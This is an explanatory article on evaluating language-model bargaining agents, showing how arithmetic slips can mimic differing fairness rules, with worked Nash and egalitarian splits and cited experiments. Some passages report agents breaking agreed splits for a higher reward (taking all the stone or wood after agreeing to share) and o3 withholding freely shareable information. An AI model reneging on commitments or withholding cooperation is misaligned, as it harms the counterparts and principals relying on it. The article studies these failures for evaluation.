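# Arithmetic and reasoning errors mistaken for fairness disagreements in language model negotiation

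## Two reasons why agents fail to agree on a fair split

In a bargaining problem, such as a wage negotiation, a treaty or the sale of a used car, two parties can both gain by agreeing, but they rank the possible agreements differently. Economists have studied these problems since the 1950s, and researchers have more recently begun to have language model agents bargain with each other. An agent here is a language model that reads messages, reasons and acts on behalf of a person or firm, called its principal. When two agents fail to agree on a split, they may have different ideas of what is fair, or one of them may have made an arithmetic error, and either cause can lead to the same demands.

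Suppose two firms can earn $100,000 from a joint project. Without it, the first firm would earn $30,000 from other work and the second $10,000. These sums are their outside options, meaning what each party gets if there is no agreement. The surplus is what an agreement yields beyond the sum of the outside options, here $60,000. Any division of the $100,000 that leaves the first firm more than $30,000 and the second more than $10,000 benefits both. Self-interest alone does not single out one division from this wide range.

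A fairness rule picks one division from those that benefit everyone. An equal split gives each firm $50,000, whatever its outside option. A Nash split, named after the mathematician John Nash, maximises the product of the two firms' gains over their outside options. If every dollar counts the same, the two gains are equal, so the first firm gets $60,000 and the second gets $40,000. A proportional split follows a stated base, such as capital. If the first firm put up 70 per cent of the capital, it gets $70,000.

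*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of agents with unequal outside options. The agents crossed a small board of coloured squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each move. On some boards, one player could reach the goal with its own chips while the other needed a trade. Without a deal, the independent player could count on 70 points and the dependent player on none. Models did poorly on these boards, but the score doesn't show why. The agents may have disagreed about what the independent player deserved, or one of them may have missed that this player could finish alone.

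For evaluating these games, an impasse should mean a negotiation that ends without agreement even though some agreement would benefit every party. Researchers who study human negotiators use the word more loosely. *Negotiation Impasses* (Schweinsberg, Thau and Pillutla, 2022) also counts talks that someone breaks off because they prefer no deal. In its survey about people's most recent failed negotiation, respondents reported that both sides wanted no deal in 17 per cent of cases, one side did in 39 per cent, and neither did in 44 per cent. Only the last group clearly fits the narrower definition, so evaluators can't learn much from a count of failed talks alone.

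### Disagreement between agents that know the payoffs

The term "normative disagreement" comes from work on machine learning agents that predates current language models. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) uses it for differences over the principles for choosing among mutually beneficial outcomes. The paper writes each principle as a welfare function, a formula that scores an outcome from all the parties' payoffs. In a normative disagreement, each party applies its own rule correctly, and this is the important condition for an evaluator.

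Their smallest example is a game in which two players each choose B or S. If both choose B, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose S, they get 2 each. If they choose differently, neither gets anything. The players can also agree to let a fair coin that both can see decide whether they both choose B or both choose S, which gives the first player (4 + 2) / 2 = 3 on average and the second (1 + 2) / 2 = 1.5.

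| Outcome | Payoffs | Total | Worse-off player | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose B | 4 and 1 | **5** | 1 | 4 |
| Both choose S | 2 and 2 | 4 | **2** | 4 |
| Fair coin | 3 and 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | **4.5** |

The utilitarian rule maximizes the total payoff, which selects B. The egalitarian rule maximizes the worse-off player's payoff, which selects S. The Nash rule maximizes the product of the players' gains, which here equal their payoffs because a breakdown pays zero, and this selects the fair coin. No weighted coin does better, because if the coin lands on B with probability *p*, the product is (2 + 2*p*)(2 − *p*) = 4 + 2*p* − 2*p*², which peaks at *p* = ½. Three players could therefore make three different demands without any of them making an arithmetic mistake. If a utilitarian insists on B and an egalitarian insists on S, both get nothing.

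The rules can disagree only because the payoffs are lopsided. If the payoffs were 3 and 2 for B, and 2 and 3 for S, every impartial rule (one that ignores which player is which) would endorse the fair coin, which gives each player 2.5 on average. Even in a lopsided game, a player may hold out for an outcome that no rule supports. Stastny and colleagues consider a choice between two outcomes, one that gives the first player 15 and the second 10, and one that gives them 1 and 11. The second player would prefer the 11, but the first outcome has the higher total (25 against 12), the higher payoff for the worse-off player (10 against 1) and the higher product (150 against 11). A second player who holds out for 11 is being selfish or has made a mistake.

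To test whether such conflicts arise in practice, they trained small reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and reward, and paired agents from separate training runs. One of the two training methods built a chosen welfare function into each agent, and its agents knew each other's rewards exactly. In games with a single obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, these pairs usually cooperated. In lopsided bargaining games, their performance fell slightly when both agents followed the same welfare function and a great deal when they followed different ones.

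The results for one of these games, in which two players collect coins on a grid, vary more than that summary suggests. On a scale where 0 is breakdown and 1 is the best result under at least one of the welfare functions, two utilitarian agents scored 0.82 and two inequality-averse agents scored 0.95. A utilitarian agent paired with an inequality-averse one scored 0.12 in one assignment of roles and 0.92 with the roles reversed. This asymmetry may mean that different rules conflict only when the party pressing for a rule is the one it would favour. Agents also sometimes mistook a counterpart's honest pursuit of another welfare function for cheating and punished it, which caused part of the damage.

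This is good evidence that agents can fail to agree even when they can see the payoffs, but the experiment was not free of mistakes. In the B-or-S game, some agents trained on the utilitarian function settled on the egalitarian outcome even with their own training partner, and Stastny and colleagues discarded those agents. Anyone who saw only the agents' play would have classed them as egalitarian. The experimenters knew otherwise because they had chosen the rule themselves. Someone evaluating a commercial language model usually doesn't know the rule and is trying to infer it from the play.

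### The same rule and a wrong figure

A capability failure is a wrong demand or decision that comes from a mistake in reading, calculating or keeping track, rather than from the rule the agent follows. Suppose the two firms' agents both favour equal gains. The first asks for $60,000. The second misreads the first firm's outside option as $10,000, calculates a surplus of $80,000, and asks for $50,000. The demands exceed the available money by $10,000, so the talks fail. An agent that believed in an equal split of the money would also have asked for $50,000.

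In some disputes, the agents disagree about the basic facts and never get to the question of what is fair. In one transcript from *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), an agent maintains that a project takes two units of stone and pays 6, while its partner maintains that the same project takes five units of gold and one of wood and pays 1. Each treats its own version as authoritative and they never settle the matter, so more fairness on either side would not have helped.

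The broad survey *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) makes a similar distinction between failures of agents that competently pursue their objectives and failures that come from incompetence. Agents may also fail to agree because they are bluffing or holding out for more, like the player who wants the 11. But agents rarely admit to bluffing, and they can cite fairness to justify almost any demand, which is another reason to check the figures before believing their explanations.

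### Why an evaluator has to tell them apart

A calculator or a better model fixes a wrong sum, but it doesn't help the utilitarian and the egalitarian above, whose sums are already right. They need a procedure for settling between rules. Stastny and colleagues tested one in which an agent accepts a set of welfare functions instead of a single one, and switches when it detects that its counterpart is following another rule and not simply cheating. In the pairing that scored 0.12, the score rose to 0.69 when the inequality-averse agent became flexible in this way, and to 0.91 when the utilitarian did. However, an agent that will accept either rule ends up with whichever one a stubborn counterpart prefers. A forum post, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, explores limiting this loss by having an agent accept less than its own fair point only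 where the counterpart also gets less than it would at that point.

If the two firms apply such a procedure to a miscount and meet halfway between their demands, the first gets $55,000, losing $5,000 because of the other agent's misreading. The talks would count as a success, but the misreading would remain uncorrected in the next negotiation.

There is experimental support for the idea that the two kinds of trouble come apart and respond to different treatment, though from a neighbouring task. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, put ten copies of a model in a group, told them to maximise the group's revenue, and had them exchange pieces of information that cost nothing to share. OpenAI's o3 reached 17 per cent of the achievable output and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 31 per cent. Both look bad. The experimenters then automated one side of the exchange at a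 time:

| Condition | What the model still had to do | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software makes every request | Share what others ask for | 15.2% | 86.4% |
| Software answers every request | Ask for pieces and submit tasks | 94.9% | 25.6% |

o3 could do the work but withheld information, while Gemini 2.5 Flash shared readily but could not do the work. o3's ordinary performance record had suggested trouble with execution, since it submitted only 45 per cent of the tasks for which it had all the information, and it took an intervention to show otherwise. Explicit instructions about what to do roughly doubled the output of models that lacked competence, and small payments for sharing helped those that lacked cooperation. These percentages don't measure how models bargain today, because the models date from 2025 and had nothing to divide between them. The method can still be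 applied to bargaining, by holding one source of failure fixed and checking whether the failure persists.

Confusing the two causes also undermines claims about what a model values, which are already shaky. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gave models a share of ten items divided among four people, asked in varying ways whether they would accept it, and examined the reasoning of three of the models. The criterion they used depended mostly on the question. Models that saw only their own bundle and valuations tended to check whether they had a quarter of the total value, while models that saw all the bundles and could swap tended to reason about their own payoff. The exception was divisions in which nobody would prefer another's bundle, which drew the same reasoning under every wording. An evaluator who concludes that a model "believes in" one of these standards may therefore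 be recording an effect of how the question was asked.

The division a model proposes may also depend on what it can compute. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) asked models to produce divisions and found that the results did not consistently match any of the fairness notions it tested. When given a menu of finished divisions instead, Gemini 1.5 Pro most often picked the one with the highest total value in each of five problems. The menu may have spared the model calculations it could not do reliably, or it may have influenced which division the model preferred. It is hard to tell which without separately checking whether a model can construct the division that a rule prescribes.

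### Who measures this, and in what order

Much of the interest comes from research on cooperative AI, which asks how AI systems can reach mutually beneficial outcomes with people and with each other. Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023) made an early attempt to test language models on this in *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, a project that Stastny helped conceive. They reasoned that if societies hand resources and decisions to language models, someone should find out before deployment how the models handle conflicts of interest. They listed understanding the payoff structure among the capabilities that cooperation requires, along with commitment and communication.

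They also insisted that the evaluator know the exact structure of each test, because the same move can be sensible in a one-off game and foolish in a repeated one. This proved difficult. They rejected 34 of the 80 prisoner's dilemma scenarios that paid writers produced. When they re-examined a sample of the model-written scenarios, they found that the paid checkers had misjudged 85 per cent of the sample. The warning about evaluators' own errors still applies, although the models in the study, GPT-3 and UnifiedQA, are long obsolete.

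Newer benchmarks are larger. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) has 1,535 high-stakes scenarios, in which frontier models reached the best joint outcome 61 per cent of the time. The Center on Long-Term Risk, where Riché and Clifton worked, has since funded experiments on language model agents that bargain under threat, reported in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026). To explain a rate such as 61 per cent, an evaluator has to examine individual failures.

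Before the negotiation, the evaluator uses code to compute the reference answer, which is the division each fairness rule prescribes given the true payoffs. The evaluator then writes scenarios in which the rules prescribe different divisions, and gives each agent a solo test to see whether it can solve the same problem without a counterpart. After the negotiation, the evaluator first checks whether there was an impasse, since the software may have misread a valid agreement. If there was one, the evaluator checks the figures in the transcript against the code, possibly with help from a judge model, a language model that labels what happened. If there is an error, the evaluator runs a correction test, which reruns the negotiation from that point with the right figure supplied. If the dispute disappears, it was only an apparent impasse, an error that looked like a conflict over fairness. If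 the dispute survives and each demand matches a rule that the agent applied correctly, the evaluator can report a normative disagreement. Some disputes will fit neither description, and the evaluator should report these separately.

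## Computing what each fairness rule demands

An evaluator should compute the reference answers before reading any transcript, because someone who reads a demand first can usually find a fairness rule that fits it. The calculation takes only a few lines of code, but the evaluator has to specify exact formulas because the names of the rules leave several choices open.

Suppose A and B can share $120 if they agree. A's outside option is $30 and B's is $10, so the surplus is $80. A contributed $40 to the project and B contributed $20. In the formulas below, *x* and *y* are the amounts that A and B get, *T* is the total, *a* and *b* are the outside options, and *p* and *q* are the contributions. One rule also uses *m* and *n*, the most that A and B could each get without pushing the other below its outside option, so *m* is 120 − 10 = 110 and *n* is 120 − 30 = 90.

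| Rule | Formula | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | *x* = *T* / 2 | 60 | 60 |
| Proportional split, by contributions | *x* = *T* × *p* / (*p* + *q*) | 80 | 40 |
| Proportional division of the surplus only | *x* = *a* + (*T* − *a* − *b*) × *p* / (*p* + *q*) | 83.33 | 36.67 |
| Nash split | Maximise (*x* − *a*)(*y* − *b*) | 70 | 50 |
| Egalitarian (maximin) | Maximise the smaller of *x* − *a* and *y* − *b* | 70 | 50 |
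| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Largest gains with (*x* − *a*) / (*m* − *a*) = (*y* − *b*) / (*n* − *b*) | 70 | 50 |
| Utilitarian | Maximise *x* + *y* | any | any |

The code should also check that each answer benefits both parties. If A's outside option were $70, an equal split would leave A $10 worse off than with no deal, and the code should report that the rule has no acceptable answer.

### How the bargaining rules work

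For the Nash split, B's gain is (120 − *x*) − 10, so the product to maximise is (*x* − 30)(110 − *x*). Its slope is 140 − 2*x*, which reaches zero at *x* = 70. Each party then gains $40, and the product is 1,600. At 60/60 the gains are $30 and $50, and the product is 1,500.

In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), Nash derived the product from four conditions that he thought a reasonable agreement should meet. No other deal should be better for both parties. Parties in symmetrical positions should gain equally. Removing options the parties would not have chosen should not change the agreement. Rescaling either party's utility, the number that represents how much it values an outcome, should not change the agreement either, because the scale is arbitrary.

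The proof starts by rescaling the utilities so that the deal with the largest product of gains gives each party a gain of 1. No available deal can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because some lottery between that deal and the first one would have a larger product. All the deals therefore fit inside a symmetrical region whose edge is the line where the gains add up to 2. In that region, the first two conditions select a gain of 1 each. That deal was available in the original problem, so removing the extra options leaves the choice unchanged.

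Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of four conditions leads to a different unique solution. Their rule gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain. A could gain at most $110 − $30 = $80 and B at most $90 − $10 = $80, so each gains half of that, or $40.

An evaluator can easily get this rule wrong in code. The formula in the appendix of Stastny and colleagues takes each party's largest payoff over everything the parties could do. Applied literally to the $120, this makes each party's best case the whole sum, so the largest gains are 90 and 110 and the split is 66/54. Nalebuff (2019), in *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, limits the best case to deals that the other side would accept, as Kalai and Smorodinsky did, and this gives 70/50.

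The utilitarian rule doesn't select a single division here because *x* + *y* is 120 however the parties divide the money, so the code should report "no unique answer". A standard search for the maximum returns the first of the tied divisions, which could be $0 for A and $120 for B, and the evaluator would then wrongly treat that division as the only utilitarian answer. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes that economists don't usually count this rule as a bargaining solution, because maximizing the total can leave a party worse off than having no agreement.

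The Nash, egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules give the same split because every dollar that A gives up goes to B, and the parties value dollars equally. *A New Approach to Fair Distribution of Welfare* (2019) also finds that the Nash and egalitarian rules match in its own setting. So when an agent demands $70 here, the evaluator can tell that the demand fits equal gains, but not which of the three rules the agent has in mind.

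Whether the Nash and egalitarian rules select the same split depends on the units. Suppose the software pays B in points, at two points per dollar, and the code treats each point as equal to one of A's dollars. This doubles the Nash product for every split, so its maximum stays at 70/50. The egalitarian rule now sets *x* − 30 equal to 2(110 − *x*), which gives A $83.33. The utilitarian rule, which selected no particular split when both payoffs were in dollars, now gives B as much as A will accept.

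People also argue about units when money matters more to one side. Nalebuff describes a negotiation between his company and a partner 2,000 times its size over how to split a $5 million saving. The partner asked for $4 million, arguing that it needed more money to get the same benefit. Nalebuff replied that if money mattered so little to the partner, it could easily give up the $4 million. The evaluator can avoid this problem by telling both agents that every dollar counts the same for both.

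### Goods that the parties cannot divide

With indivisible goods, the rules lead to different allocations, and the code has to list the possible ones. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* gives an example with three goods. The first person values them at 45, 20 and 35, and the second at 35, 40 and 25. Suppose their outside options are 20 and 30, and no money changes hands. There are 2³ = 8 ways to hand out all three goods.

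| Goods for the first person | Payoffs | Gains | Product of gains | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 and 100 | −20 and 70 | excluded | 100 |
| First | 45 and 65 | 25 and 35 | **875** | 110 |
| Second | 20 and 60 | 0 and 30 | 0 | 80 |
| Third | 35 and 75 | 15 and 45 | 675 | 110 |
| First and second | 65 and 25 | 45 and −5 | excluded | 90 |
| First and third | 80 and 40 | 60 and 10 | 600 | **120** |
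| Second and third | 55 and 35 | 35 and 5 | 175 | 90 |
| All three | 100 and 0 | 80 and −30 | excluded | 100 |

The Nash and egalitarian rules both select payoffs of 45 and 65. The egalitarian rule does so because the minimum gain at those payoffs, 25, is the highest in the table. The utilitarian rule selects 80 and 40, which have the highest total. If the second person's outside option rose from 30 to 45, those payoffs would still have the highest total, but the second person would do better by walking away.

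Before multiplying the parties' gains, the code must exclude any allocation that leaves either party below its outside option. If the parties may throw goods away, they could discard all three and get nothing. Both would be below their outside options, but (−20) × (−30) is 600, the same product as for the utilitarian allocation. With higher outside options, an unfiltered search could easily select a deal that leaves both parties worse off than no deal.

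The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule needs an adjustment here because no allocation gives both people the same fraction of their largest gains, which are 60 and 45. Stastny and colleagues write the rule as minimising the difference between the ratio of the two people's gains and the ratio of their largest gains, but the result then depends on who is listed first. With the first person's gain on top, the rule selects the allocation of 45 and 65. With the second person's gain on top, it selects 80 and 40. Maximising the smaller of the two fractions is safer because it gives the same answer in either order. It selects 45 and 65, where the fractions are 25/60 and 35/45, because the smaller one, 42 per cent, is higher than the smaller fraction in any other allocation.

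Nash's paper contains a good test for the code. Bill owns a book, whip, ball, bat and box, and Jack owns a pen, toy, knife and hat. They can barter but have no money. Of the 512 possible allocations, Nash's solution is the one where Bill gives Jack everything but the box and gets everything but the hat in return. By Nash's valuations, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. The gains are unequal because neither can pay the other.

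### Choices to make before the negotiation

The word "proportional" is ambiguous until the evaluator names the base. A split proportional to contributions gives A $80 of the $120, while one proportional to outside options, which are 30 to 10, gives A $90. The result also depends on whether the parties divide the whole or only the surplus, as the $80 and $83.33 in the first table show. The three-good example states no contributions, so it has no split proportional to them. Kalai's 1977 paper on the egalitarian rule has "proportional solutions" in its title, so an agent or a judge model that uses the word may not mean a split by contributions or outside options at all.

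The next choice is whether to count outside options. The egalitarian rule gives 70/50 if it compares gains and 60/60, the same as an equal split, if it compares total payoffs. The Nash rule includes outside options by definition, as *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) points out, while the utilitarian sum doesn't need them. Leaving them out of the three-good example makes the Nash rule appear to select the utilitarian allocation, because 80 × 40 = 3,200 is more than 45 × 65 = 2,925.

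This can happen by default in ready-made software. NegMAS, a Python library for simulating negotiations, has separate functions for the Nash, Kalai, Kalai–Smorodinsky and highest-total points. According to its documentation, *nash_points* assumes outside options of zero if the user doesn't supply the parties' utility functions. An evaluator who passes it only a list of payoffs from the three-good example would get 80 and 40.

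The evaluator must also decide whether the parties may use lotteries or payments. Nash's proof relied on lotteries, and allowing them changes the answer for the three goods. The parties could choose the 80-and-40 allocation with probability *p* and the 35-and-75 allocation otherwise. The product of their expected gains is then (15 + 45*p*)(45 − 35*p*), which peaks at about 1,032 when *p* = 10/21. This exceeds the product of 875 from the allocation with payoffs of 45 and 65, so that allocation is no longer the Nash answer.

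If the parties can pay each other and one point is worth the same to both, they should choose the allocation with the highest total and then equalise their gains with a payment. The first person takes the first and third goods and pays the second 25 points. This leaves them with 55 and 65 points, a gain of 35 each. So the same valuations and rule can produce three different reference answers, depending on what the instructions permit.

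### Ties, rounding and tolerance

The code should return every tied answer, such as both B and S under the Nash rule in the earlier B-or-S game if the players can't toss a coin. An equal split of the three goods can also produce a tie. If the parties must hand out every good, the smallest possible difference between their payoffs is 20, which they can reach with either 45 and 65 or 55 and 35. If they may discard the second good, they can get exactly 35 each, but both would prefer 45 and 65. The evaluator should decide beforehand whether an agent that asks for 35 each is applying the rule correctly.

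Outside options can also produce borderline cases. In the three-good example, giving the first person only the second good leaves that person with exactly 20, the value of the outside option. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark based on business-school negotiation exercises, requires a strict gain for a deal to count as mutually beneficial, since someone who is indifferent may reasonably walk away. *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) counts a deal as valid if neither party loses. Either convention is workable, but evaluators who use different ones may disagree about whether a beneficial deal existed.

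Rounding each share separately can make the total wrong. If A and B had $121 to share, the Nash split would be $70.50 and $50.50, and rounding both up would hand out $122. The code should instead test the whole-dollar splits that add up to $121. Here, $71/$50 and $70/$51 tie, since both have a product of 41 × 40 = 1,640. Whole numbers or exact fractions are also safer than decimals for detecting ties, because tiny rounding errors can make equal products come out different.

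The tolerance is how far a demand may lie from a reference answer and still count as a match. It must be less than half the distance between the two closest answers. For A, those are $80 and $83.33, so the limit is about $1.66. With a tolerance of $2, a demand for $82 would match both. At that tolerance, the five answers of $60, $70, $80, $83.33 and $90 would cover 23 of the 35 whole-dollar demands from $58 to $92. An agent that picked whole-dollar demands at random from that range would appear to follow some principle about two-thirds of the time.

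A benchmark's fairness score may be much too broad for this purpose. Liu and colleagues divide each party's gain by the largest possible joint surplus and count a deal as fair if the product of the two results is at least 0.20. When A and B share the full $80, any deal that gives A between about $52 and $88 meets that standard. That range includes the equal split, the Nash split and both divisions by contributions. The benchmark also counts deals within 0.05 of the efficient frontier as efficient, a margin of $4 here. These thresholds are reasonable for finding very wasteful or lopsided deals, but they can't show which rule an agent followed.

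An agent's arithmetic should be judged by a stricter standard than its demands. When agents in PieArena report their own payoffs from a deal, Zhu and colleagues count a figure as correct only if it is exactly right. They also record the sign of the error, which shows whether the agent overestimated or underestimated its payoff.

### When an agent cannot know the figures

Nash assumed that each party fully knows the other's preferences. Many current evaluations don't make this assumption. Liu and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues, for example, keep each agent's payoffs and outside option private. The evaluator's code can still compute every reference answer because it has both sides' instructions, but an agent often can't. Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026) write in *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* that older negotiation software needed the counterpart's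 payoffs or had to estimate them during repeated interactions.

If A knows the $120 total and its own $30 outside option but not B's, it can compute an equal split, and also a proportional split if the contributions are public. To compute equal gains, it has to guess B's outside option, *b*, and its share is then 30 + (120 − 30 − *b*) / 2, or 75 − *b*/2. A guess of zero gives $75 and a guess of $20 gives $65. An agent that asks for $75 because it guessed zero has applied the Nash rule correctly to a guess that is $10 too low, so the evaluator shouldn't record an arithmetic error.

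In addition to the reference answer, the evaluator therefore needs to calculate what each rule demands given what the agent had been told at the time. If the instructions say that B's outside option is between $0 and $20, any demand from $65 to $75 is consistent with equal gains. When an agent records its own estimate, the evaluator can put that number into the formula. The agents that Liu and colleagues built, for example, write down an estimate of the counterpart's limit before every message.

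## How a wrong sum comes to look like a different idea of fairness

An agent that knows every figure can still ask for the wrong amount, and the wrong amount is often exactly what another fairness rule prescribes. In the running example, A and B share $120, with outside options of $30 and $10 and contributions of $40 and $20. The Nash split is 70/50, the equal split is 60/60, and the proportional split by contributions is 80/40. An agent could make any of these six slips with those numbers:

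| Slip | Wrong demand | Correct demand | What the demand looks like | Trace in the working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the outside options out of the Nash product | B asks for $60 | $50 | Equal split | A product of the two shares, with no 30 or 10 subtracted |
| Reading a 2:1 ratio as "one half" | B asks for $60 | $40 | Equal split | 20/40 where 20/60 belongs |
| Swapping the outside options | B asks for $70 | $50 | Greed, or extra help for the weaker party | B's outside option given as $30 |
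| Taking proportions of the wrong base | A asks for $90 | $80 | Proportional split by outside options | 30/40 where 40/60 belongs |
| Stating shares that don't add up to the total | B asks for $60 | $50 | Equal split | $70 for A and $60 for B in the same message |
| Misremembering an earlier offer | B asks for $60 | $50 | Equal split, or bad faith | A reference to an offer that nobody made |

When B leaves out the outside options, it maximises *y*(120 − *y*) instead of (*y* − 10)(90 − *y*), where *y* is its own share, and the peak moves from 50 to 60. With any other total, the same mistake puts the peak at half the total. An agent that always makes this mistake therefore divides every sum equally, and an evaluator won't expose it by changing the total or the outside options.

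The ratio slip is easier to catch. B contributed half as much as A, or a third of the total, but takes half of the $120. If B explains that it is dividing in proportion to contributions, the explanation doesn't fit its demand, because a proportional share would be $40. Someone who believed in an equal split would have no reason to mention contributions.

When B swaps the outside options, it correctly works out that each party should gain $40, but adds its gain to $30 instead of $10. None of the rules in the previous section gives B $70. An evaluator might conclude that B is bluffing, or that it thinks the party with less to fall back on deserves more.

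A's demand for $90 is an error only if A meant to divide the money in proportion to contributions, or if the instructions said to. Otherwise A has correctly applied a different proportional rule. A could also calculate its two-thirds share of the $80 surplus but forget to add back its outside option, so that it asks for $53.33 and looks generous.

The last two slips resemble cases in the transcripts published with *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, where two agents buy from a shared supply and both get nothing if together they ask for more than there is. In one game, an agent offered to take six of the ten units of stone, and its partner agreed to take the other four. The first agent then announced that it would take all ten and told its partner to use "wood and the remaining stone", although no stone would remain. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* classes this as abandoning a commitment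 for a higher reward, and the agent did write in its private reasoning that taking ten units would bring a higher reward than sharing. But it also assumed there that its partner could still get stone, so it was both greedy and wrong about the total.

In another game, an agent proposed to take two stone and eight wood, leaving its partner eight stone and two wood. The partner accepted and bought its agreed share. The proposer then bought all ten units of wood. In its private reasoning, it recalled that the partner would take "around 5-8 stone as discussed" but didn't mention the agreement on wood. The researchers call this "proposer amnesia". Ten units of wood would have let the agent run its best project twice, for 18 points instead of 9, so anyone who saw only the purchases would suspect a double-cross.

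Agents can also disagree even when both their figures are correct, as in the dispute over a project's cost described earlier. The game gives each agent its own private projects but reuses the same labels, so each agent was describing its own "project c" and mistakenly assumed the other meant the same project. An evaluator who checked both statements against one agent's instructions would wrongly blame the other agent.

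### Why the demands alone cannot reveal the cause

Suppose the talks end with A asking for $70 and B asking for $60, which together exceed the total by $10. The first two rows below explain these demands equally well. The other two rows show different demands with the same gap.

| Demands of A and B | What happened | Demands once the figures are right |
|---|---|---|
| $70 and $60 | A follows the Nash rule and B the equal split | $70 and $60 |
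| $70 and $60 | Both follow the Nash rule, but B leaves out the outside options | $70 and $50 |
| $80 and $50 | A follows the proportional rule and B the Nash rule | $80 and $50 |
| $90 and $40 | Both follow the proportional rule, but A uses the wrong base | $80 and $40 |

Any method that uses only the demands must classify the first two rows the same way, so it will get one of them wrong. The size of the gap doesn't help either. The $80 and $50 are both correct and come from a real conflict between rules, so checking the arithmetic doesn't resolve the dispute. In the second and fourth rows, the corrected figures add up to $120, and the dispute disappears.

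There may be a third explanation for the $70 and $60. If B didn't know A's outside option and guessed $10, the Nash rule would give B $60 without any arithmetic mistake. Stastny and colleagues note that reasonable agents can differ in this way when information is incomplete, because it may be unclear which beliefs they should act on.

The problem extends to every demand strictly between zero and $120, because some misreading of the outside options would make each one a correct Nash split. When both parties value money linearly, the Nash rule gives B half of (120 + *b* − *a*), where *a* and *b* are the outside options of A and B. *Learning From a Piece of Pie* (Chiappori, Donni and Komunjer, 2011) gives this formula as the usual textbook case. If B demands *d*, the demand follows from any pair of outside options for which *b* − *a* = 2*d* − 120. For a demand between $60 and $120, B could have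 taken A's outside option as zero and its own as 2*d* − 120. For a demand between zero and $60, B could have taken its own as zero and A's as 120 − 2*d*.

Some of these misreadings are much more plausible than others. B arrives at $60 if it reads A's outside option as $10 or its own as $30, and both numbers appear in the instructions. B would have to read A's outside option as $56.67, which isn't in the instructions, to arrive at $36.67, its share when the parties divide the surplus by contributions. An evaluator can reasonably take a misreading more seriously when it uses a number from the instructions, but it remains a guess until the evaluator confirms it in the transcript.

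Economists face a similar problem when they study real bargains. Chiappori and colleagues show that if an observer knows neither how the parties value money nor how they value having no deal, any efficient division can be a Nash split. Nash bargaining theory becomes testable under fairly mild assumptions, for example that each party has some characteristic that affects only its own payoffs, and that the value of having no deal doesn't depend on the size of the total.

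Chambers and Echenique (2014), in *On the consistency of data with bargaining theories*, consider an observer who knows the outside options but not the parties' utilities. If the outside options are equal and never change, the Nash, utilitarian and egalitarian rules all make the same weak prediction. When one party gets more in one bargain than in another, every other party must get more too, and if anyone gets nothing, everyone must get nothing. If B gets $50 of $120 in one negotiation and $75 of $180 in the next, all three rules fit because both parties get more the second time, but none would fit if B had received less while A received more.

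An evaluator of language models is better placed than these economists, having written the payoffs and being able to tell both agents that every dollar counts the same. Chambers and Echenique point out that the three theories make different predictions when the total, the outside options and the utilities are all known. But the evaluator doesn't know what figures the agent had in mind when it made its demand, and that alone makes the demand ambiguous again.

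More observation of the same kind may not show whether a negotiator got a sum wrong or has a different idea of fairness. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation. They explain this behaviour with a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and may do so badly. They prove that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because we can define a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward function is.

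Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule this out, because a planner that ignores the reward function is very simple. They also argue that for any sensible explanation, there is another of about the same complexity in which the person wants the exact opposite and plans in the opposite way. In the $120 negotiation, the simplest explanation of B's demand is that B wanted an equal split and calculated it correctly, so an evaluator who always prefers the simplest explanation will never discover that B left out the outside options.

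Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer has to add assumptions that can't be drawn from the behaviour alone. An evaluator who reads an agent's working usually assumes that it shows how the agent arrived at its figure. This is usually sensible, but an agent can also choose a number first and write a calculation to fit it.

An experiment in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) shows how misleading a record of outcomes can be. Three copies of the model Qwen3-Next-80B each represented a group and had instructions to get the most for it. One of them, the proposer, chose one of four plans, and every group got its outside option unless all three representatives voted for that plan. In one game, the outside options were 41, 42 and 42 points. The second representative asked for a plan worth 51, 58 and 60. The proposer chose one worth 77, 33 and 71, and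 the second representative voted no.

The plan would have left the second representative's group nine points below its outside option, and the representative had already asked for a plan that benefited everyone. Someone who saw only the vote might think it had blocked the deal because it objected to inequality. The proposer's choice is harder to explain. It could have offered a plan worth 57, 47 and 50, which would have given it more points than the requested plan and still benefited everyone. It may have been greedy or failed to see that its offer couldn't pass.

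Ali ran 60 games in which two copies of the proposer saw the same payoffs, request and reminder that an offer needed three votes. One copy also saw how many groups would gain under each plan. That copy reached 31 agreements that benefited everyone, compared with 6 for the other. Both were instructed to maximise their own group's payoff, so that goal alone doesn't explain the difference. Ali cautions that the copy shown the counts may have picked a plan marked "three" without working anything out. Two of the four plans benefited everyone, so choosing at random would have put such a plan to the vote about half the time, which is roughly what that copy achieved.

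### The same slip when the goods are indivisible

In the earlier three-good example, the Nash rule gives the first good to the first person and the other two to the second, for payoffs of 45 and 65. If the first person leaves out the outside options when applying the rule, they calculate payoffs of 80 and 40 instead, so they ask for the third good as well. The second person, who has calculated correctly, also asks for the third good, and neither will give it up.

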